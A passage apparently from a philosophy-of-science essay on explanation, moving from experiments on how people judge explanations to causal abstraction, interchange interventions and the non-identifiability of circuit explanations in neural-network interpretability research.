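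Jansson prefers to see an account of explanation as a statement of norms that scientists already follow, perhaps without having put them into words. The account can disagree with some of their judgements, but it has to fit the central, well-understood cases, and it should help people understand what the parties to a major dispute were arguing about. If it can't, Jansson thinks it is probably a proposal for new norms rather than a description of the existing ones.

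An account of this modest kind can still show that everyone is wrong about a particular case. Vasil and Lombrozo (2022), in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, recall the two maternity clinics of the Vienna General Hospital in the nineteenth century. About 10 per cent of mothers in the First Clinic died of puerperal fever, compared with less than 4 per cent in the Second. Doctors who also performed autopsies delivered the babies in the First Clinic, and midwives delivered them in the Second. Suppose everyone at the hospital had agreed that something about the First Clinic's rooms explained the deaths. They would presumably also have said that a barometer doesn't explain a storm, because turning its needle doesn't change the wind. By that standard, the rooms explain the deaths only if moving the doctors and their patients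 to other rooms would have saved lives. It wouldn't have, because the doctors carried the infection on their hands. When Ignaz Semmelweis made them wash their hands, the number of cases fell.

In this example the standard comes from the doctors' own practice, but whether the rooms meet it depends on how the fever spreads. This is a reply to King's worry that an account that defers to science can only repeat current opinion. The doctors' agreement about the rooms would have had no weight against their own reasons for rejecting the barometer.

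Jansson's method limits how often a philosopher can overrule scientists' judgement. Anyone who rejects a central case must explain how competent people came to misjudge it. Woodward tries to do this when he diagnoses the worry about action at a distance. Craver begins to do so too, suggesting that people who know how ion channels work find it hard to look at the Hodgkin-Huxley equations without reading the mechanism into them, so they credit the equations with what they learned elsewhere. That may well be true of some neuroscientists, but it doesn't account for Hodgkin and Huxley, who claimed a sufficient explanation in 1952 without knowing about the channels.

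The method is also less effective against a community whose norms are different throughout. A committed astrologer might reject the barometer but accept Kennedy's horoscope, and might say the norms of astrology permit this. An argument like Craver's is more useful here, since nobody can use the horoscope to find out what would have kept Kennedy alive.

### Experiments on what people call an explanation

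If the norms are implicit in what people do, experiments might help to find them. *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power* (Colombo, Bucher and Sprenger, 2017) reports five online experiments, each with 203 to 208 participants who were not recruited as scientists. Participants read four short reports of invented studies. Two reports had hypotheses that people in an earlier test had found credible, such as that anabolic steroid use is associated with physical strength. The other two had incredible hypotheses, such as that eating pizza is associated with immunity to flu. Participants rated how far they agreed that each hypothesis explained the results, from −3 to 3.

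Credible hypotheses received higher ratings in every experiment. In the first, they averaged 1.14 and the incredible ones 0.26. Whether the report said that one thing "leads to" another or "is associated with" it made no significant difference. In the second, the word "causes" raised the ratings, but only for the incredible hypotheses. The third varied the size of the study, and reports on about 10,000 people averaged 0.73, compared with 0.21 for reports on about five people.

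The fourth experiment varied the strength of the evidence. In one version of the steroid report, 50 of 120 users were exceptionally strong, compared with 7 of 120 non-users. In the other version the figures were 26 and 24. Stronger evidence raised the ratings a great deal when the hypothesis was credible and hardly at all when it wasn't. (With pie charts instead of percentages, in the fifth experiment, it helped the incredible hypotheses too.)

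Someone who thinks that pizza can't prevent flu has a good reason to doubt that it explains why the pizza-eaters stayed well, because a false hypothesis usually doesn't explain. Participants may have treated credibility as *evidence* that a hypothesis explains, or credibility may have been part of what they meant by "explains". The ratings are consistent with both possibilities. The experiments weren't designed to separate them, so they don't show that people count whatever they already believe as explanatory.

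Vasil and Lombrozo came closer to testing a particular norm. They told participants about unlikely pairs of facts, such as that people raising twins were better at detecting an approaching tsunami. Some participants rated how strong the causal relationship was and others how good the explanation was, both from 1 to 9. Vasil and Lombrozo varied how closely the two facts went together, and whether participants read about a mechanism (parents of twins get used to noticing small differences). In their second experiment, with 251 people, these changes had the following effects:

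| Change | Rise in causal rating | Rise in explanation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation instead of almost none | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Full mechanism instead of none | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A mechanism therefore mattered more to explanation than to causation, although an earlier experiment in the series had found no significant difference of this kind. This gives Craver some support, since people seem to want a mechanism from an explanation in particular. But it doesn't suggest that they require one. Correlation alone raised the explanation ratings three times as much as the mechanism did.

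Neither study asked scientists, but *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications* (Waskan, Harmon and Horne, 2014) did. It reports that both scientists and lay people require an explanation to make its subject intelligible. *Explanation classification depends on understanding* (Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo) describes the 2014 study's design. Participants read about a scientist's model of gamma-ray bursts from a distant galaxy. In one version, the scientist comes to understand the bursts through the model; in another, somebody could but nobody has yet; in a third, the model predicts well but is too complex for anyone to understand. Participants were more willing to call the model an explanation when it had produced understanding.

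Taken as a norm, this would have the odd result that a model could explain gamma-ray bursts only once someone understood it. In some of the experiments, the version where the scientist succeeds also mentions large-scale patterns that he found in the model, and Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo note that participants may have been responding to those. They tried to avoid this problem by using much simpler explanations, and still found that judgements about whether someone had given an explanation depended on whether the people involved seemed to understand.

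They also describe two views of how a philosopher can use such findings. If part of the philosopher's job is to describe people's concept of explanation, the findings constrain any theory. If the job is to say what people ought to count as an explanation, the findings can still reveal biases to guard against. On Jansson's method they would do both, since a pattern in people's judgements could reflect a norm or a common mistake. Trout, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, gives a reason to suspect a mistake in this case. Scientists as well as lay people treat the feeling of understanding as a sign of a good explanation, and Trout attributes that feeling partly to overconfidence and hindsight. One way to tell a norm from a mistake is to show people their own conflicting answers and see which they give up. A physicist who learned that a model was called an explanation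 only because a colleague had become comfortable with it might well stop calling it one, or might decide that understanding is what makes a model explanatory.

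## What do structural fit and intervention mean inside a neural network?

Hodgkin and Huxley needed the voltage clamp to control a single variable in a nerve. A researcher studying an artificial neural network can set any internal value to any number, run the rest of the computation and read the result. If structural fit and intervention can ever determine whether a model is explanatory, they should do so for neural networks, where researchers can easily carry out experiments that philosophers usually only imagine.

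Many interpretability researchers rely on a definition called causal abstraction, which combines structural fit and intervention. It gives exact conditions for saying that a network carries out a particular algorithm, and on small examples it rules out wrong algorithms very well. But it rules out almost nothing unless researchers restrict how the network's states may correspond to the algorithm's steps, and they disagree about which restrictions are justified.

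### Two routes to one result

Suppose someone changes a value inside a network and wants to describe the effect in the algorithm's terms. One way is to run the changed network and translate its final state into values of the algorithm's variables. The other is to translate the change itself, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both ways give the same result for every change under consideration. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express this with an equation, which in slightly different notation is

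τ(Run(*L*[*i*])) = Run(*H*[ω(*i*)]).

*L* is the low-level system, here the network, and *H* is the high-level one, the algorithm. *L*[*i*] is the network under intervention *i*, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions. Both come from an alignment map, which assigns internal states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables.

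This is a demand for structural fit. An alignment map has to preserve the relation between an intervention and its result, just as the mapping between water tanks and a food chain had to preserve the relation *feeds*. The map may send many network states to one algorithm state, so the match is usually a homomorphism rather than an isomorphism. Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement is similar, since it requires a barometer's capsule and lever to respond to tampering as the model implies. The demand also seems to escape Newman's argument that any collection of things can have any structure, because the relation to preserve is specified in advance.

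### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The answer is 1 if the first pair and the second pair agree in being equal or in being unequal, and 0 otherwise. (Psychologists use a version with shapes and faces. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, and pigeons have not.) The obvious algorithm has three steps:

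- *B*₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and 0 if not.
- *B*₂ is 1 if the last two inputs are equal, and 0 if not.
- The answer is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal, and 0 if not.

Their network has two hidden layers between its inputs and its output. The first has four units, two for each pair:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

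If a pair is equal, both of its units are 0, and if it is unequal, one of them is 1. Write *p* for *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *q* for *h*₃ + *h*₄. The second layer then holds max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output unit multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds them up, and replaces a negative total by 0:

*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)).

An output of 0 stands for the answer 1, and a positive output stands for the answer 0. If exactly one pair is unequal, *y* is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither is unequal, or both are, *y* is 0. (The minus signs are essential. With +0.99, two unequal pairs would give 1.98 and therefore the wrong answer.)

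The alignment map matches *B*₁ with the first two hidden units and *B*₂ with the other two. Each variable is 1 if its two units are equal and 0 otherwise. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

Researchers test the match with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace some internal values with those produced by another input, the source. Here the base is 0,0,1,0, the source is 1,1,1,1, and the swap affects only the second pair's hidden units.

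| Run | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | Network's output | *B*₁, *B*₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 0,0,1,0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source 1,1,1,1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Base, with *h*₃ and *h*₄ from the source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The swap moves the network's output from 0.01 to 0. In the algorithm, the matching swap changes both *B*₂ and the answer from 0 to 1. The network and the algorithm agree here and for the other 255 ways of choosing a base and a source for this swap. The proportion of swaps on which they agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy, which here is 100 per cent.

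A perfect score is stronger evidence of which algorithm the network follows than a perfect record of correct answers. Another algorithm could compare the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, and then compare the results. With inputs of 0 and 1, it always gives the same answer as the first algorithm, since both answer 1 exactly when the number of ones is even. But the network can't be following this second algorithm, because its hidden units lose the information that the algorithm's first step needs. They are all in the same state for 0,0,0,0 as for 1,1,0,0, although the first and third inputs are equal in 0,0,0,0 and unequal in 1,1,0,0.

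The test uses only values that some input produces, because other values can make the network and the algorithm disagree. For example, if someone forces *h*₁ to 1,000 when the second pair is unequal, *y* is 999 − 0.99 × 1,001, or 8.01, and the network gives 0. The algorithm, with both pairs unequal, gives 1.

### Rotating the hidden values

Trained networks are seldom as tidy as this one, because a single unit often contributes to several things at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that has two inputs, 1 for true and 0 for false, and should output "true" only if both are true. Its hidden units are, to two decimals,

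*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. For two true inputs the sum is 1.88, and for any other inputs it is at most 1.28.

Suppose the algorithm stores each input in its own variable before combining them, and a researcher matches *h*₁ with the first variable. With 0,1 as the base and 1,1 as the source, replacing the first variable's value with its value from the source should make the answer "true". The same swap in the network changes *h*₁ to 0.60 and leaves *h*₂ at 0.94. They add up to 1.54 and the output is still "false", so the algorithm appears to be wrong.

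But the network takes the two inputs as the coordinates of a point, and its hidden units hold that point rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the point back, swaps the first coordinate and rotates the point forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true". So the network does follow the algorithm, but in different coordinates from the ones the researcher first chose.

Distributed alignment search looks for such rotations automatically. It gradually adjusts the rotation to increase the agreement between the network and the algorithm, both of which stay fixed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried it on a network they had trained on the pairs task, with random vectors as the objects and 16 units in each hidden layer. They compared three algorithms, all of which give the correct answer on every input. Guessing would score about 0.50.

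| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare both pairs, then compare the results | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Compare the first pair, then do the rest in one step | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Copy the first object, then do the rest in one step | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Each score is the best of three runs, with eight dimensions for each variable. Without rotations, the best score for the first algorithm was 0.73. The 0.52 in the last row is as important as the 1.00 in the first, because it shows that a rotation can't make every algorithm fit this network.

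A perfect score doesn't prove that a network stores the variable it was matched to. In their other experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model, BERT, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "someone in a taxi" implies "someone in a car". An algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second scored 1.00. But splitting the part of the network that matched this variable into two parts, one for each word, lowered the score only to 0.98. Swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation between them, so the network may not have worked out the relation at that point. The same kind of split failed for the pairs task, where the score was 0.51.

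### Any algorithm fits, given a free choice of map

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits alignment maps to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such limit the test is nearly empty. If a network solves a task, then *every* algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of it under some reversible map, provided that four further conditions hold:

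- It is possible to number the inputs one by one, as it is for finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.

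The theorem covers tests that use only values some input or earlier swap could produce, as researchers' tests normally do. The conditions are fairly easy to meet. For instance, Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer (the design behind most language models) whose settings are still random satisfies the second condition with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

A toy example shows the idea behind the theorem. A network could read the four inputs of the pairs task as a binary number from 0 to 15 and look up the answer in a list, without comparing any inputs. Yet we can translate each number into four values: whether the first pair is equal, whether the second pair is equal, the first input, and the third input. The translation is reversible because these four values determine the number.

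In the same swap as before, the base 0,0,1,0 is the number 2, which translates into "equal, unequal, 0, 1". The source supplies "equal" for the second comparison, which gives "equal, equal, 0, 1". This translates back to 0,0,1,1, or the number 3, and the list gives the answer 1 for it, as the algorithm requires. All the comparing happens in the map, and a second map of the same kind makes the rival algorithm fit just as well.

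The general proof works similarly, layer by layer. Because every internal state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's values from that state. The spare unit preserves the remaining information. Because every output is reachable, the map can turn the altered values back into a state that leads to the required answer. The hand-built network for the pairs task is exempt from the proof only because it violates the second condition by treating 0,0 and 1,1 alike.

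King argued that every model passes Bokulich's structural test. A similar claim has now been proved for neural networks with unrestricted maps, even though the test involves interventions as well as structure. The researcher has specified the relation to preserve, but can still choose what it relates.

### Random networks that pass the test

Because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: selections of individual neurons, rotations, and reversible neural networks of various sizes. On the pairs task, rotations again scored much worse in the third layer than in the first. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the drop disappeared, and the algorithm that compares both pairs scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The apparent discovery about where the network makes its comparisons was therefore partly a result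 of using rotations.

They then tried networks with random settings, which had learned nothing about the task. The most powerful maps scored over 80 per cent. But the algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50 per cent, even when the map was a reversible network. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small, since the random networks seemed to contain the information.

Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of the Pythia language model, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to supply the missing name in sentences like the earlier one about Ann and Tom. The proposed algorithm records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two, then outputs the other name. Only the two largest models ever learn the task. Yet the algorithm reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size,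 before any training. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task.

A score of 100 per cent is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned an algorithm, but the complexity of the map may be evidence. The largest Pythia model began to master the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The network apparently computes more of the algorithm itself as training proceeds, so a simpler map is enough.

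Sutter and colleagues are drawn to the idea that the simplest adequate map shows what the network really computes, but they say they can't justify it formally. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even a rotation may learn part of the task on its own.

### Which maps should count?

One reason to trust linear maps, such as rotations, comes from how networks work and doesn't depend on researchers' convenience. Each unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the current values, so it can immediately use information that lies along a direction. Information that only an elaborate map can recover would take more computation to use.

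It is only a rule of thumb, though. Some small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, store a symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's length, and no linear map separates the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable this way, but that could change. Sutter and colleagues also point out that anyone who allows only linear maps has already assumed how networks store information, and so can't use the test to find out.

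A more flexible policy is to allow any map but count its complexity against it. Interpretability researchers have already debated this policy for probes, small models trained to read some property off a network's internal states. A powerful probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network. Researchers proposed several ways of weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on one. It makes sense to penalise complexity, since a complicated map may perform the algorithm's computation itself, but there is no good rationale for any exact penalty. King raised the same problem about how many w-questions a model must answer to be explanatory.

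*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids learned maps. Its method simplifies a network by replacing some of its mechanisms and keeping some of its activations as the variables of the simpler model. The map is fixed before the test, so it can't learn the task. The drawback is that the variables must be the network's own activations, and in the network trained on the pairs task, a match restricted to individual neurons never scored above 0.73.

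Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept the theorem. They describe a circuit for the pairs task in which one part records whether the first pair is equal, but no other part uses the record. Another part computes the answer from all four inputs in a single step. With a suitable map, the algorithm that makes two comparisons still fits this circuit. To set the algorithm's first comparison to "unequal", a researcher has to set the record to 0 and give the other part a new rule, which ignores the first pair and outputs 1 when the second pair is unequal. This is contrived, but it gives complete control of the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They are inclined to say that the circuit does implement the algorithm, since an account based only on manipulation and w-questions gives no reason to deny it.

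They deny that every such implementation *explains* much. Researchers observe a small sample of what a network does, and they want to know what it will do on new inputs or after more training. If a child who succeeds with shapes and faces really compares pairs, and can tell "up" from "down", the child should also succeed with arrows. On this view, a good map is one that helps predict such cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how well language models would do on altered versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira.

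The two networks for the pairs task show why this is a good standard. Both give the right answer for all 16 inputs, and both fit the algorithm if the map can be chosen freely. The list has no entry for the input 5,5,3,4. For that input, the hand-built network gives *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, so its output is 0.01 and its answer is 0, which is correct and is what the algorithm "compare the pairs" predicts. The network's equation also shows that the algorithm's predictions will fail when both pairs are unequal and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

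An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, and its accuracy was low. A general procedure for finding the right name should work for new names, so the map had apparently memorised something about the particular names in its training data. In their main experiments, however, powerful maps did work on test examples that were not used in training.

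Judging maps by prediction still involves testing them with interventions, but it also requires the match to hold over a wider range of inputs. It is therefore not a return to the view that a good predictor is a good explanation, which fails because barometers predict storms without explaining them. Hitchcock and Woodward made much the same demand when they required an explanatory generalization to be invariant. Researchers' interests do play a part, because someone has to decide which new inputs matter. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that for one fixed behaviour of one fixed network, it's hard to see what more anyone could ask than a causal match. Once researchers have fixed the range, though, whether the match extends to it depends on the network.

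### Pathways that the network doesn't use

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can make a network appear to contain a mechanism by joining two unrelated directions. One direction separates inputs into two groups, and the other changes the output when someone pushes the network's internal state along it.

Their first example is an algorithm that no competent speaker of English would follow. It uses a singular verb if the subject is masculine and a plural verb if the subject is feminine, so "the woman next to the counter" would continue with "are". Suppose that part of a network's state consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, but nothing in the network uses it. The second controls the verb, which is singular if the number is negative and plural if it is positive.

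A linear map can keep the first number and subtract it from the second. "The man" has the numbers −1 and −1, which become −1 and 0. Replacing the first number with the one from "the woman" gives 1 and 0. Adding the first number to the second reverses the map and gives 1 and 1, so the verb becomes plural. The subject's gender seems to have changed the verb, although the network never uses gender to set the verb's form.

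The swap changes gender, but it also changes the grammatical number that controls the verb, so it affects the outcome by a second route. It therefore doesn't meet the definition of an intervention on gender, just as lowering the air pressure doesn't count as an intervention on a barometer's reading. But this diagnosis depends on which variables we use. In the map's coordinates, the swap changes only the first coordinate and holds the second fixed, as Woodward requires. Franklin-Hall's complaint that Woodward's account doesn't tell us which variables to use is therefore a practical problem here.

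Still, one reason to prefer the original variables is that they describe gender as having no effect on the verb, which avoids a coincidence. In the map's coordinates, whenever the subject changes from "the man" to "the woman", the second value has to change by exactly enough to cancel gender's supposed effect.

*Parasite Features* proves that a linear map of this kind must exist if there is a direction that separates the two groups of inputs, there is a direction that steers the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each. The two directions can be completely unrelated. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

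Using rotations followed by a further linear map on just two dimensions, the researchers made a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Nobody would have seriously proposed that algorithm, but their second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, carries the one, and gets 91. A model that works this way should have an internal variable for the carry. Other researchers had already proposed such a variable for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. Replacing the variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81.

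Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the slightly more flexible maps seemed to find it, and the swaps changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. Yet the model can evidently add without the two dimensions the maps picked out. When the researchers removed them from its internal state, it still added correctly 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Removing two random dimensions made no difference on average, so the chosen ones may contribute a little. Language models can also sometimes compensate for a missing part.

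The researchers also moved the internal state step by step through the two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, which controls the verb, the direction that separated the inputs could line up with the direction that changed the output. For the carry and for gender, the two directions were at right angles.

This gives a reason to exclude some maps, however simple they are. An alignment should use pathways that the network itself uses when nobody is intervening. This principle is hard to apply because *Parasite Features* doesn't define exactly when two directions are causally independent. It offers two signs of independence: the features are unrelated in the data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect what the other does. For gender and verbs, knowing English is enough to recognize the first sign. For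 the carry, the algorithm was reasonable, so it took separate experiments to raise the doubt. One experiment took the same direction that distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one, and linked it to changing the answer by amounts other than ten. Adding by carrying never makes those changes, but the maps could produce them too.

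## Can tests of interpretability claims be independent of what researchers accept?

Two incompatible explanations of a network can both pass the same test. If that happens often, the tests can't be why researchers settle on one of them, and perhaps that one counts as correct only because they have settled on it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow it only one value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that only one explanation passes a given set of tests.

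### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every circuit (a subset of the neurons and connections). They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer.

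They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. A single neuron often allows more than one reading. Suppose a neuron holds the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1. If we count both 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. Now suppose a circuit has two such neurons and outputs 1 only when the sum is 1. We can read either neuron as OR and the other as AND, and the output is then correctly "OR but not AND". We can't read both as OR, because the inputs 0,1 and 1,1 would then look the same but lead to different outputs. The test excludes some readings but leaves more than one. In the actual experiment, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average.

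Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms instead of circuits. They took two algorithms for exclusive or and used interchange interventions to search the network for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in all. Together with the interpretations of circuits, these bring the total to more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible. They call two explanations incompatible if both answer the same question with the same kind of simplification, but describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places.

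Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. A bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

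These figures probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, since two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a connection that does nothing. Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for simplicity, such as by preferring the smallest circuit, didn't single out one explanation either. Combining tests might help more, since the 85 circuits only had to work on their own, and nobody checked how their readings held up under interventions. But adding interventions can't be the whole remedy, because the 159 matches did pass a test that used them.

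### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The task was again to supply the missing name in sentences like the one about Ann and Tom. They found a circuit that could do the task with all connections outside it set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, yet each picked the right name every time. After 20 such searches, 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

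A control experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt their conclusion that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. When they deleted the first circuit and kept everything else, the model picked the right name 46 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The 96 connections the two circuits share may be essential, or the second circuit may behave differently alone than inside the full model. In both cases, a circuit's success on its own doesn't show that the full model does the task that way.

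They also found a chain of three connections that picks the right name 86.7 per cent of the time by itself. Deleting any one of the three from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but deleting any two lowers it to about 31 per cent. Interventions on the full model therefore show that the chain matters, even though no single connection in it is indispensable.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested small groups of neurons more thoroughly. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Yavuz replaced the values of 12 selected neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is (Simba), and the models then preferred "Simba". Across three small language models and up to 11 such questions each, this kind of swap changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while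 swapping 12 random neurons never did.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz measured them all. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened mostly when the model's initial margin in favour of the right answer was small, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small margin after seeing some of the data. The claim that certain neurons change the answer is therefore much weaker than the claim that the answer depends on those neurons alone. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, one of the main limits of such explanations is that it is hard to tell whether a computation researchers have found is sufficient or is one of several that jointly produce the behaviour.

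Circuits that look different may also be doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies an earlier sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). They used common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. Circuits found with one kind of token also worked on the others, although the circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

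To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The tests found the difference. Experiments can therefore sometimes show that two rival explanations describe the same mechanism, but the test must be strict. A common way of scoring a circuit keeps every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search did not select, and this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

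### Two analysts with the same network

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of how the systems work. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts who used circuits for this would file the same account. Mahale studied GPT-2 on the task with missing names and varied seven choices, including the search method, what to put in place of a deleted value, how to score a circuit and how large a circuit to accept. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each of these circuits into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

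Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent) attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers, and the next most common (28 per cent) to its late layers. Analysts who all used the same scoring method, the most influential choice, would still disagree 59 per cent of the time. Leaving size out of the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size reduced the disagreement to 27 per cent. Random circuits of the same sizes produced 38 per cent disagreement, so the search methods do find something, but not enough for two analysts to rely on.

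Requiring a circuit to do the task would easily remove some of this disagreement. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits picked the right name only about half the time, so this standard would exclude them. But circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections still led to different statements in roughly half of the comparisons.

Mahale also found that the circuits didn't get the same examples right. Their agreement scored 0.015 on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy, and 1 is perfect agreement. This may not contradict Makou and colleagues, whose circuits were interchangeable, because they used one search method throughout and varied the tokens, while Mahale varied the methods. Different methods may well find parts of the model that do different things.

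Chen and colleagues found that some of the choices that change the result have no justification. One widely used method goes through a layer's attention heads in numerical order, although the numbers mean nothing, and a different order produces a different circuit. Another method finds different circuits if the names in the sentences change from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. A third choice, how much of the model's output a circuit must reproduce, is less arbitrary. When circuits for the missing names had to reproduce all of the model's output probabilities, any two shared at least 34 per cent of their connections. When they only had to get the name right, the minimum fell to 6 per cent. These requirements set different things to explain, and it isn't surprising that the more demanding one leaves fewer explanations.

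### Definitions and virtues

One response is to define more carefully what an explanation has to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation of a network to meet four conditions:

- it is about the network itself, not the software around it;
- it refers to things that are really in the network;
- it gives a causal chain without gaps;
- it makes predictions that could turn out false.

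Whether the steps of such an explanation match the network's own depends on the network. But researchers have to choose which inputs to use, how to measure closeness, and how close a match must be, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. They agree with the saying that people can interpret a network only at a given level of precision.

They also argue that each network has a single idealized explanation, which researchers try to approximate. They defend their realism about such explanations with a version of the no-miracles argument for scientific theories, that a theory's success would be a miracle if it weren't at least roughly true. The results of Méloux and colleagues are a problem for any simple use of this argument, because if thousands of incompatible explanations do equally well on the tests, passing them can't be a reason to believe any particular one.

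Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose further criteria for choosing between explanations that meet the four conditions. They distinguish *virtues*, which make an explanation more likely to be true, from *values*, which are the properties researchers happen to prize. This matters for the dispute over acceptance because a whole field could value the wrong things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability researchers undervalue some virtues. For example, researchers usually explain one task at a time and seldom ask whether the same parts of a network could explain several tasks.

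One of the virtues is being hard to vary. An explanation *E* has it if no small change to *E* would raise

log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*),

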